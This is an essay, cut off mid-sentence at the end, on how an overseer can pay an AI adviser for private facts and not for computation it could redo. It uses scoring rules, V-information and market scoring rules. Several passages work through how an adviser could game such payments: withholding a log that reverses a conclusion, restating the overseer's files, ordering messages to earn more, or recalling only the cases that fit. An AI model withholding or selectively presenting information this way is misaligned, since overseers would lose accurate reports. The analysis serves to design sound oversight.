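# Paying AI systems for information the overseer lacks, and not for computation it could redo

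## What the overseer is paying for

People who train AI systems to give advice, or who buy advice from them, have to decide which answers to reward and how much. The reward may be money, such as a prize for finding a fault in a program, or a number that a model is trained to maximize. The *overseer* is the person or weaker AI system that sets the reward and wants a correct belief or a sound decision. The *adviser* is the AI system that collects the reward. The adviser can be ahead of the overseer because it has facts that the overseer lacks (an information gap) or because it has reasoned further from facts they both have (a computation gap). A reward for being right rewards both advantages at the same rate.

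*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on reasoning under practical limits, uses weather forecasting to distinguish a lack of information from a lack of computing power. Forecasters are short of information because the United States has only about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers. Even with perfect and very fine-grained observations, they would be short of computing power to run their models on them. A client who pays for a sharper forecast may therefore be paying for a new radar or for a bigger computer. Most clients need not care which, but one who already owns the radar data and has an idle computer ought to care a good deal.

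No single work poses and solves the whole question of how to pay an adviser for its facts without also paying it for reasoning the overseer could redo, but several lines of research answer parts of it. Proper scoring rules, which are payments for probability forecasts, encourage honest forecasts when the truth comes out later. Prediction markets built on these rules pay each forecaster only for improving on the previous forecast. When the truth never comes out, peer prediction compares reports with one another. Experiments with debate (two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge) and consultancy (one system argues for a single answer, which may be wrong) measure how much a less informed judge can learn from a better informed advocate. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) treats buyers of information and human raters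 of an AI model's answers as facing the same problem: the supplier knows more than whoever sets the price. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute's list of open problems for economists, includes the questions of what information strategic AI models will choose to reveal and which mechanisms would improve disclosure. It lists the case of an overseer with much less computing power than the AI under a separate heading.

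### Facts, redoable work and checkable work

Suppose a friend is helping a couple plan their wedding. The friend mentions that two of the guests separated last week. This is private information, because the couple could not have learned it from their own papers, however long they studied them. The friend also adds up the caterers' quotes in the couple's folder and tells them which is cheapest. This is redoable computation, because the couple had the quotes and could easily have done the sums themselves. Then the friend gives them a seating plan for 120 guests that keeps every quarrelling pair at separate tables. This is checkable computation, because the couple can check the plan in ten minutes, though they might have spent weeks failing to find one. The plan contains no fact that they lacked, since they supplied the guest list and the list of quarrels.

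*Private information* consists of facts that the adviser has and that the overseer could not derive from what it holds, however long it computed. *Redoable computation* is a derivation from the overseer's own material that the overseer could carry out within its budget. *Checkable computation* is a derivation that the overseer could not find within its budget but can verify once the adviser shows it. Only the two kinds of computation depend on the budget, so a faster computer or an extra engineer turns checkable work into redoable work but doesn't give the overseer access to private facts. Some derivations are too hard for the overseer to find or check, so it has to take the adviser's word for them, much as it does for private facts.

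Faults in public software show how quickly a useful report can become redundant. Anyone can read the code of the Linux operating system, so in principle anyone could work out every fault in it. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication" on the project's security list, because different people find the same things with the same tools. He concluded that "AI-detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret". According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. The first report of a fault may well be checkable computation for maintainers who had the code for years and missed the fault, but the tenth report only repeats the first.

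### Paying for an honest forecast

If the adviser answers with a probability, the overseer can pay it using a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and the eventual outcome into a payment. The obvious formula, which pays the forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened, can reward a dishonest report. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a forecaster believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of being sunny, 20% of being cloudy and 10% of being rainy. On average, an honest report earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, while falsely claiming that sun is certain earns 0.70.

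A *proper* scoring rule is one under which the forecaster's expected payment is highest when it reports its true belief. The *log score* is proper. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. For a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who believes p and reports q expects the score S(q) = p log₂ q + (1 − p) log₂(1 − q). The advantage of honesty is then

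S(p) − S(q) = −[p log₂(q/p) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

≥ −log₂[p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · ((1 − q)/(1 − p))] = −log₂ 1 = 0.

The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Equality requires q = p. The quantity on the upper line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q). It measures a payment as well as a penalty because, as *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) notes, a log score measured from an earlier forecast q averages exactly D(p‖q) when p is the correct forecast.

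Developers already use proper scoring rules to train language models. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one gives a model reason to guess when it is unsure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative in which the model also states its confidence, which is graded with a proper scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) does this with the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence. These rewards depend on the answer, the confidence and the truth, but not on what the overseer could have worked out alone.

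*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the standard result that, among forecasters who start from the same prior beliefs, whoever has more information earns a higher proper score on average. But a higher score doesn't show that a forecaster had more information. An overseer who hasn't finished reading its own files will also score worse than someone who has, so an outsider can't tell from the scores alone whether the winner had more information or had done more work on the same information.

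### Counting information in bits

The log score has a second use, which is to connect payment with the standard measure of information. Write H for the *entropy* of a yes-or-no question, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It measures uncertainty: 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.881 bits at 0.7 and 0.469 bits at 0.9. The *mutual information* between a question F and a piece of evidence Z is the average number of bits by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about F:

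I(F;Z) = H(F) − H(F|Z).

*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction, counted after someone already knows a third thing, X:

I(F;Z|X) = H(F|X) − H(F|X,Z).

If X is everything in the overseer's files, this formula assigns no value to restatement. Any summary, sum or inference that the adviser computes from X alone has zero conditional mutual information with F, because whoever fully knows X already knows everything that follows from it. But the formula assumes an overseer with unlimited computing power, for whom redoable and checkable work are both worth nothing.

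The value of an AI system's information depends on what the overseer already knows, even before computing limits are considered. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as how much it could reduce the loss of a decision-maker who used it perfectly, and show that under the log score this value equals the mutual information. An AI system's value to a particular person is the value of both their signals together minus the value of the person's own. This can differ greatly from the value of the AI system's signal alone. An AI system that reads the same X-ray as the radiologist may be worth a lot to a layman and almost nothing to the radiologist, and a better model may add only information that the radiologist already has.

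Standalone accuracy can also understate a signal's value. Amin and colleagues consider a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, and a doctor and an AI system that each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms on 1% of healthy patients. One alarm leaves the chance of disease at 6.5%, too low to treat. Two independent alarms bring it to 83.1%. The AI's signal is nearly useless alone but valuable to someone who also has the doctor's. An overseer who paid for standalone accuracy would overpay in the X-ray case and underpay in this one.

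### A software update that may contain a fault

An example can separate what the overseer could derive from what only the adviser knows. An overseer has to decide whether a software update contains a fault F, and initially puts the probability at 0.5. It has files X, say the changed code and a set of test results, and working through them would raise the probability to 0.7. The adviser has worked through X too, and also holds a private log Z from a machine that the overseer cannot see. The log raises the estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 with probability 2/3 and lowers it to 0.3 with probability 1/3. The numbers are consistent, since 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

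Let the overseer pay the log score of the adviser's forecast minus the log score of its own first guess, once the truth is out. If the adviser's forecast is 0.9, it expects

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

If the forecast is 0.3, the same sum gives 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) = 0.119 bits. Weighting each payment by its probability gives an average of 2/3 × 0.531 + 1/3 × 0.119 = 0.394 bits.

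An adviser with no log at all, who merely read the overseer's files and reported 0.7, would expect 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.119 bits. So 0.119 of the 0.394 bits pays for the derivation, and the remaining 0.275 pays for the log. The entropies confirm it. After the files, uncertainty stands at H(0.7) = 0.881 bits; after the log it averages 2/3 × 0.469 + 1/3 × 0.881 = 0.606; the difference is 0.275. This is I(F;Z|X) for the files as they happen to be. (Strictly, the conditional mutual information averages over all the files that the overseer might have had.)

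The division looks quite different in single cases. Suppose the log has moved the estimate to 0.9. Valued at this final belief, the step from 0.5 to 0.7 is worth 0.9 × log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.3/0.5) = 0.363 bits, and the step from 0.7 to 0.9 is worth 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168 bits.

| Final belief | Chance | Pay measured from 0.5 | For the derivation (0.5 to 0.7) | For the log (0.7 to final belief) |
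|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.531 | 0.363 | 0.168 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.119 | −0.370 | 0.489 |
| Average | | 0.394 | 0.119 | 0.275 |

When the log agrees with the files, about two thirds of the payment goes to work the overseer could have done. When the log contradicts them, the derivation pointed to the wrong answer, and the log's share is more than the whole payment. The division also depends on the convention of taking the files before the log, which suits this purpose because the overseer already has the files.

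The adviser's contribution is 0.394 or 0.275 depending on the *baseline*, the forecast that the overseer reaches alone with a stated computing budget. Both answers appear in the literature on human–AI teams. Amin and colleagues condition on everything the person knows, which gives 0.275. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, condition on the person's actual decisions, reasoning that any information people use will show up in what they decide. If the overseer has left the files unread and sits at 0.5, that approach credits the adviser with the full 0.394. This is reasonable for their purpose of finding help that people would benefit from. In their experiment, people improved more on their unaided decisions when the AI model offered more of this complementary information. As a basis for payment, though, it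 pays the adviser for information the overseer could have obtained by reading the files. Finding the 0.7 in practice, before anyone has done the reading, is a separate measurement problem.

### Why the split matters

At $1,000 a bit, the overseer in the example pays $394 on average and gets $275 worth of private fact. Over many questions, the other 30% of the money goes to restatement. Reviewers' time is also limited. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in the bounty programme on October 1, 2026, after a rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of them invalid. Those submissions were mostly wrong and not merely redundant, so this is not a pure case of paying for restatement, but it shows how an open offer of payment, combined with cheap computation, can use up the attention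 that useful reports need.

A lazy baseline distorts the adviser's choice between questions. On a single question whose answer will be revealed, the honest forecast stays optimal, because moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the payment by an amount that does not depend on what the adviser says. But suppose there is another update about which the adviser has no private facts, and the overseer's own unread files would move its estimate from 0.5 to 0.95. Measured from 0.5, that question pays 0.714 bits, nearly twice as much as the question with the log. An adviser with time for only one of them will restate the files and leave the log unreported. Measured from what the overseer could derive, restating the files pays nothing and reporting the log pays 0.275 bits.

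An adviser has a more direct reason to withhold information when the overseer must pay before anyone learns the truth and values the advice by its own final belief. Suppose the overseer starts at 0.5, the derivation alone would move it to 0.7, and adding the log would move it to 0.3. The overseer's measured gain is 0.119 bits either way, since D(0.7‖0.5) and D(0.3‖0.5) are equal. The log reverses the conclusion but earns the adviser nothing extra, so if producing it takes any effort, the adviser does better to withhold it. If the baseline is 0.7 instead, disclosing the log earns 0.489 bits and withholding it earns zero.

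A correct baseline does not always fix this. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a seller with two private facts about an event that the buyer thinks is 10% likely. The first fact raises the probability to 40%, and the second then lowers it to 20%. Judged by the buyer's final belief in each case, disclosing only the first fact is worth about 0.45 bits, while disclosing both is worth about 0.06. Both facts are new to the buyer, so no adjustment for work the buyer could redo would fix the problem.

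There is a serious case for paying for derivations anyway. An overseer's time may be its scarcest resource, and an answer it could have reached in two days is worth having now. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* helps balance the complaints about duplicate reports. According to its headline, such fixes accounted for most of the progress in the latest kernel, and one part of it, BPF, had more AI-written fixes than bug reports. All of that work started from code the maintainers already had.

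Microsoft faced the same question when paying for reports of security flaws. Microsoft (2019) explained that it used to pay 10% of the normal award for a flaw it already knew about, because the report told it nothing new. It then began paying the full award for the first outside report, because it is valuable to learn what outsiders can discover. Such a report adds nothing about whether the flaw exists, but it does show that an attacker could find it, so what counts as new depends on what the company wants to learn. Under the rules in Microsoft's FAQ, later duplicates earn nothing, though one containing information previously unknown to the company may earn a differential.

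The objection is correct that derivations can be worth money, but they shouldn't be priced in bits. At $1,000 a bit, moving from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7 costs $119 whether the overseer's files take five minutes to read or a fortnight. An overseer who can redo the work should never pay more for it than redoing it would cost, so derivations need a separate price based on the labour they save.

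## Measuring what the overseer could work out alone

In the software example, the overseer could value the adviser's log only because the example supplied the forecast that the overseer's own files justify, 0.7. A real overseer has to work out that forecast. The entropy formulas can't be used to do this, because they describe a reasoner that has already drawn every conclusion from the material it holds.

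Factoring a large number shows how much such a reasoner differs from a real overseer. RSA-896 is a public 270-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two primes and set as a challenge. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, prints the two 135-digit factors, found on September 19, 2026 with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anyone can check them by multiplication, and the last three digits do agree (919 × 489 = 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391). Because the number determines its factors, their conditional entropy given the number is zero, so conditional mutual information assigns the answer no value. Yet Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, says the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years.

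An overseer with 30 GPU-years to spare could therefore find the factors itself, while one with a laptop could only check them. Better methods also change what an overseer could work out alone. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers reduced the computation needed to forge signatures for 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys, while keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. A stated budget should therefore include the software and the date as well as the hours of computing.

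Ordinary probability theory also assumes a reasoner without limits. In Bruno de Finetti's account, a person's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets at those odds would guarantee that the person loses money. *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that only a logically omniscient reasoner, one certain of every logical truth, can meet this standard. The standard therefore makes it irrational to give even odds on a digit of an unknown factor, although that is the only sensible thing to do before the search for the factor has finished.

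### Information relative to a budget

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reasoner with a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. V might contain all linear models, or all neural networks of a certain size, or every program that finishes within an hour. Each method f takes the evidence X and returns a probability forecast f[X] for the question F. The *V-entropy* is the lowest average log penalty that the methods in the set can reach:

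H_V(F|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](F)].

*V-information* is the drop in that penalty when the evidence becomes available:

I_V(X→F) = H_V(F|∅) − H_V(F|X),

where ∅ stands for no evidence. If V contains every possible method, the formulas reduce to Shannon's entropy and mutual information. Adding methods to V can only lower the V-entropy or leave it where it was.

With this definition, computation can have a value. Xu and colleagues compare an encrypted text with its decryption. Both have the same mutual information with, say, the topic of the text, because an unlimited reasoner could turn one into the other. But for a set of language-processing methods that can't break the code, the encrypted text has about zero V-information and the plain text has much more. In Shannon's theory, by contrast, no processing of X can increase its mutual information with F (the data processing inequality).

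To pay an adviser, the overseer needs to know what the answer A adds to the files X that it already has. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply the formula:

I_V(A→F|X) = H_V(F|X) − H_V(F|X,A).

Hewitt and colleagues developed the method to study the inner layers of language models. Researchers used to score a layer alone, score a simple baseline alone, and subtract. Like standalone accuracy in the disease example, subtraction can undervalue evidence that is useful mainly in combination. When Hewitt and colleagues gave the baseline to both predictors, the measured contribution of one layer of ELMo, an early language model, rose from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. Likewise, if an adviser sends only a private log and hasn't read the overseer's files, the overseer should score the log together with the files.

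Presentation also affects the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can carry a lot of information about something but offer little that a given model can use if the encoding is highly nonlinear. A correct answer that the overseer can't follow has low V-information for the same reason. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the pointwise version of the measure, which applies to a single question, can even be negative. Only the average over many questions is guaranteed not to be.

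Conditional V-information is meant to exclude computation the overseer could redo, but it does so imperfectly. Suppose an overseer has an hour and could derive A in fifty minutes. If the adviser provides A at the start, the overseer has the full hour for further inferences instead of ten minutes. So A has some value, unless there was nothing more to infer. Conditional V-information also doesn't separate private facts from checkable computation, since both lower the penalty.

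A more serious difficulty is that the formula uses the best method in V, however hard that method is to find. For RSA-896 alone, a program that prints the factors is short and runs instantly. If V contains all fast programs, it includes this one, so the V-entropy of the factors is zero even for an overseer who doesn't know them. The measure makes sense only over many numbers, and even then it leaves out the computation needed to find a good method.

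In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also count the length of the method. They consider programs P that run within a time limit T and choose the one that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], which is the program's length in bits plus its average log penalty on the data X. The chosen program's length is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T, and its average penalty is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, H_T. Writing the answer into the program doesn't lower the total, because the program grows by about as much as the penalty shrinks.

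Time-bounded entropy describes the surprise of a limited overseer quite well. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has k bits and the string has n, the string's Shannon entropy stays at k however long the string gets. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is nearly n and its epiplexity is close to a constant, assuming that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from the data, whether or not that structure bears on the question at hand. It is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to pay for an answer, though it is useful for thinking about what a trained model has learned.

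When computing time is limited, the total information in a set of messages can depend on their order. Someone who receives two large primes and then their product learns nothing from the product, but someone who receives the product first still learns something from the primes. In Shannon's theory, which sets no limit on computation, the total is the same in either order. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded totals differ for functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If an overseer paid for each item separately, an adviser could earn more by sending the product before the primes. Scoring the whole answer at once against a single baseline prevents this.

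### Running the baseline

In practice the overseer need not search through every method in V. It can attempt the question itself and see what forecast comes out.

1. Freeze the material. Save a dated copy of everything the overseer holds, including its tools and the public sources it can search, and leave out anything that came from the adviser.
2. State a budget in hours, money or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).
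3. Run the overseer, or a copy of it, on the frozen material without the adviser's answer.
4. Record the forecast before anyone opens the answer. Any payment will count from this number.
5. Raise the budget, say by doubling it, and repeat until the forecast stops moving.

The fourth step prevents a kind of cheating that Demski describes in *Problem of Old Evidence*. If a forecasting site gave points for questions already settled, newcomers could claim that they would have predicted all of them perfectly. An overseer that sets its baseline after hearing the answer can similarly claim that it would have worked out the answer alone, and may well believe it.

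An AI overseer's unaided forecast is easier to measure than a person's, because its operator can start a fresh copy from a saved state, while a person can't unread an answer. A commenter in the forum discussion *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* argues that nobody can prove they had never heard of a crucial piece of evidence, but researchers could train a language model only on texts from before the battle of Waterloo and then ask it for forecasts. Another commenter doubts that this would separate the model from later evidence so cleanly. The same doubt applies to baselines, because a copy's forecast is not unaided if its training data included web pages that repeat the adviser's finding.

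Several runs on the same budget will usually give different forecasts, and the overseer can average them. The averaged forecast's log score is at least as good as the average log score of the individual runs, so if two runs give 0.6 and 0.8, the overseer should record 0.7.

With the log score, the overseer has no motive to exaggerate what it could have worked out alone, provided it records its baseline forecast before seeing the answer. The payment is the adviser's score minus the baseline's score, so the overseer pays least on average when the baseline's expected score is highest. Because the log score is proper, the overseer maximizes that expected score by recording its honest forecast.

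### What a wrong baseline costs

Suppose the overseer of the software update stops early and records 0.6, when a full derivation from its files would give 0.7. Whatever the adviser reports, the payment is then 0.222 bits too high if the update has a fault, since log₂(0.7/0.6) = 0.222, and 0.415 bits too low if it has none, since log₂(0.4/0.3) = 0.415. The files justify a probability of 0.7, so the average error is

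0.7 × 0.222 − 0.3 × 0.415 = 0.031 bits.

The adviser collects 0.306 bits on average instead of 0.275. The V-entropy is 0.912 bits for an overseer whose estimate gets no further than 0.6 and 0.881 bits for one that finishes the derivation, which is the same difference of 0.031 bits. If 0.6 was the best the overseer could reach within its budget, that difference paid for computation it could check. The overseer wasted the money if it had time left, because it could have redone the work itself.

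| Baseline recorded | Average pay (bits) | Overpayment (bits) | Overpayment at $1,000 a bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.394 | 0.119 | $119 |
| 0.60 | 0.306 | 0.031 | $31 |
| 0.65 | 0.283 | 0.008 | $8 |
| 0.70 | 0.275 | 0 | $0 |
| 0.80 | 0.316 | 0.041 | $41 |
| 0.90 | 0.497 | 0.222 | $222 |

Close to the right value, the overpayment grows roughly with the square of the error, so the last part of a derivation is often not worth doing. Moving the baseline from 0.5 to 0.6 saves $88 a question, but moving it from 0.65 to 0.7 saves only $8. If the next doubling of the budget costs $10 in computing, the overseer should stop at 0.65. Overshooting is also expensive, since an overseer that wrongly settles on 0.9 overpays by more than one that never opens its files.

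The overseer won't know in advance that the right figure is 0.7, but it can compare budgets on past questions whose answers it has since learned. If those questions were all like this one, the difference in log score between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.7 would have a standard deviation of 0.29 bits per question. The overseer would need about 350 questions to bring the standard error down to half of the 0.031-bit difference it is trying to detect. Xu and colleagues prove a general guarantee for estimates of V-information, but it covers the worst case, so guaranteeing an error below 0.03 bits with 90% confidence would take more than a million questions for forecasts between 1% and 99%.

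### When to trust a forecast that has stopped moving

A forecast may stop changing long before the overseer has worked out everything it can from its material. A factoring program typically reveals nothing about the factors until it finishes, so an overseer that raised its budget on RSA-896 from an hour to a day would have seen no progress. Finzi and colleagues found a similarly abrupt change when they trained neural networks to predict the later states of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change according to a simple local rule. Networks that predicted the final state directly improved gradually with more computing, probably by learning which patterns recur and how they collide. Networks that worked through the intermediate states did worse at first, then suddenly overtook the others once they had enough computing to carry out the whole simulation. Finzi and colleagues think such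 jumps are uncommon with natural data and ordinary budgets. A plateau is therefore reasonable evidence that the overseer has finished, and a longer plateau is stronger evidence, but the overseer might still discover something with slightly more computing than the largest budget tried.

More reasoning can also keep changing a forecast without improving it. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) both report that longer reasoning can make a language model's stated confidence less reliable. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* compares budgets of roughly 0, 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens and subtracts the model's accuracy from its average confidence at each. These budgets are very short for models that now work on a task for hours, so the result may not apply to them. But comparing confidence with accuracy is easy, and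 the 0.9 row of the table shows why it matters. An overseer should choose the budget whose forecasts scored best on past questions, which may not be the largest. It can also use its record to correct its forecasts. If events it called 90% likely happened 70% of the time, it should enter 0.7.

### Knowledge stored in a model's weights

The procedure is easiest to apply when the adviser's advantage is a document, such as the private log. But often the advantage is in the adviser's *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Suppose a developer has trained the adviser on a million past software updates and records of which ones later failed. The adviser gives a new update a 0.9 probability of containing a fault. It has no log to show, and it may have no chain of reasoning to show either, because its forecast relies on a pattern for which each of the million examples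 gives only slight evidence.

Whether this regularity is private information depends on what the overseer has. If it has never had the records, the regularity reflects facts it could not derive. If it has the same records, it could in principle train its own model, so the adviser's advantage is computation. AlphaZero, which Finzi and colleagues discuss for a different purpose, is an extreme case. It learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Its weights fill megabytes, but they contain no facts beyond what follows from those rules. Most advisers have learned from a mixture of public text and material the overseer has never seen, and there is no clean way to sort their weights into facts and reasoning.

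Even with the records, the overseer may also be unable to use them as well as the adviser can. It can look up similar updates, but training adjusts the adviser's weights towards whatever predicts well, and no search by the overseer is certain to find the same regularity. Similarly, someone who watches every bit that crosses a network connection may miss an attack that a trained detector would catch. Asking the adviser for an explanation may not help if the only one available is that similar updates have tended to fail. The overseer could refuse to reward anything it doesn't understand, but then the adviser has no reason to use much of what it learned in training. If the overseer rewards good results instead, it has to trust its own measurement of them, and the adviser may know things about the results that the overseer does not.

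V-information is a poor guide here because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, it limits the time needed to run a predictor but not the time needed to find one. Their rule of thumb is that training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while running it on a file of M tokens takes about 2NM. For a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Running the network on a 10,000-token file takes 2 × 10¹³, or one six-millionth as many. If V is the set of all networks of that size, it already contains the trained one. The overseer then gets credit for a regularity it would have needed an entire training run to discover, so it pays the adviser too little.

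A fair compute budget therefore has to include training. The overseer can train a model within that budget on the records it holds, and use the model's forecast as the baseline. This takes a lot of compute for one question but may be reasonable for thousands. Epiplexity gives a rough idea of how much structure such a run would extract. Finzi and colleagues estimate it from the training curve, as the area between the model's error during training and its final error. In their comparison, web text had more learnable structure than chess games or small images, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. If the figure is high, looking up individual records will probably miss something, but the structure may have nothing to do with software faults.

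### The paradox of ignorance

In a report on reasoning without logical omniscience, Paul Christiano, then a student at UC Berkeley, described a case in which more computing seems to make the overseer worse at learning, contrary to what one would expect. *New report* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the report, describes the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency for limited reasoners without losing useful inferences.

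*The two update problem part 1* describes two reasoners who want to know whether some property holds for every number. It does, but their axioms are too weak to prove it. Both can use a machine that tests any number they choose, though larger numbers take longer. The weak reasoner tests small numbers, can't predict the results, and becomes more confident in the general claim each time the property holds. The strong reasoner has already proved that the property holds for the small numbers, so it gives those cases probability 1. It learns nothing when the machine confirms them and has to wait for results on large numbers.

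Suppose, for instance, that both initially give the general claim a probability of 0.1, and the weak reasoner thinks that if the claim is false, each number has the property with probability 1/2. Five successful tests multiply the weak reasoner's odds on the claim by 32, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 0.78. The strong reasoner stays at 0.1. This could cost an overseer money. An adviser might remind a strong overseer of five results it had proved itself, point out that all of them fit the general claim, and move it from 0.1 to 0.78. If the claim later turned out to be true, a log-score payment would be log₂(0.78/0.1) = 2.96 bits, even though the adviser had supplied no new facts.

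Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who opened the forum discussion on old evidence, replies that the strong reasoner is right to be less convinced. It knows other causes that explain why the small numbers have the property, so those cases support the general claim less. Likewise, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on. If the weak reasoner learned of these causes, it should lower its confidence too.

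Abram Demski partly accepts this reply. If a reasoner is certain of the cases but gains no confidence in the general claim, it must think the cases are little evidence for that claim, so in a sense it has decided not to learn from them. But Demski thinks the reply works only when the causes have something in common that fails to extend to larger numbers. If each case has its own unrelated explanation, the run of successes begins to look like a coincidence, and confidence in the general claim should rise. Another participant adds that confidence should also rise when the "causes" are just the calculations, unless someone picked the cases. Gietelink Oldenziel answers that the causes were meant as other evidence, and agrees that the cases should still be some evidence for the general claim.

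Demski's distinction seems right to methodical software testers, who gain confidence when many unrelated tests pass, even if they can explain each pass separately.

The caveat about picked cases matters more when an adviser is involved, because the adviser can choose to recall only the results that fit.

Demski's underlying question is whether a more accurate starting belief always leads to a more accurate belief after learning, particularly when a proper scoring rule measures accuracy. In the example above it does not. Before any tests, the weak reasoner gives a probability of 0.1 to the truth, which is that the general claim and all five results hold. If the strong reasoner had started at 0.11, the log score would have ranked it ahead before the tests. After them, it would still be at 0.11, while the weak reasoner would have reached 0.78.

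Gietelink Oldenziel also proposes a way to make credit independent of the order in which facts arrive. The *Shapley value* of a fact is its contribution averaged over every possible order of learning. This is attractive for beliefs but unsuitable for paying an adviser, because the overseer would pay for information it already had. Suppose an adviser only restates the overseer's files and so moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. The adviser contributes 0.119 bits if it comes before the files and zero if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.059 bits.

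The safer remedy is to change how the overseer runs its baseline. One requirement for a good limited reasoner in *Logical Induction* is that old evidence should count in favour of a new theory that explains it. An overseer can approximate this by asking its copy for a forecast on the general claim before the copy works through the cases, and again after each one. It should also ask the copy what the finished cases suggest when taken together. If the copy's forecast then rises from 0.1 to 0.78 without help, the adviser earns nothing for its reminder.

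## Paying when the outcome will become known

An overseer that has recorded its baseline can often wait to see who was right. Within a few months, everyone can see whether the software update failed or ran without trouble. If payment can wait until then, the overseer can use a *market scoring rule*, which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised to combine several people's forecasts into one.

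### A chain of forecasts

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes the scheme as a scoring rule that people share. There is always one current forecast. Anyone may replace it, on condition that they take over the cost of paying the person who made it. With the log score, it works like this:

1. A sponsor, who funds the payments, posts an opening forecast r₀.
2. The first forecaster replaces r₀ with r₁, the next replaces r₁ with r₂, and so on up to a final forecast r_T.
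3. When the outcome w becomes known, the forecaster who made forecast t receives b × [log₂ r_t(w) − log₂ r_{t−1}(w)]. Here r_t(w) is the probability that forecast t gave to w, and b is a price in dollars per bit.

Forecasters can't change the forecast they inherit, so each does best by reporting their honest belief, as under an ordinary proper scoring rule. Anyone who makes the forecast worse owes money, so Hanson asks forecasters to deposit their largest possible loss in advance.

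When the payments are added up, every forecast except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum *telescopes*:

b[log₂ r₁(w) − log₂ r₀(w)] + … + b[log₂ r_T(w) − log₂ r_{T−1}(w)] = b[log₂ r_T(w) − log₂ r₀(w)].

Suppose three people in turn move the forecast probability that the update has a fault from 0.5 to 0.7, back to 0.6 and then to 0.9, and the update does have a fault. At $1,000 per bit, the first person receives $485, the second loses $222 and the third receives $585. The sponsor pays a net $848, the same amount a single forecaster would have earned for moving the forecast directly from 0.5 to 0.9.

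The sponsor's loss is limited because no final forecast can give the true outcome a probability above 1. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives the maximum loss as b log N when the sponsor opens with equal probabilities on N outcomes. For a yes-or-no question at $1,000 a bit, that is $1,000. Hanson's *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007) shows that a sponsor who opens with an honest belief can expect to pay at most the entropy of that forecast. For an overseer that has read its files and opens at 0.7, this is $881. But the overseer needs more than that in reserve, because it could owe $1,737 if the update turns out to be sound.

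An ordinary betting market would be of little use to an overseer with a single adviser, because nobody will bet against someone they know is the only person with any information about the question. Hanson's scheme doesn't need a second trader, since with one forecaster it is a scoring rule.

### Letting the overseer move first

Suppose the overseer opens with its baseline, the probability p(F|X) that its files X justify. The adviser also has the private log Z and moves the forecast to p(F|X,Z). At a price of one unit per bit, the adviser's average pay is

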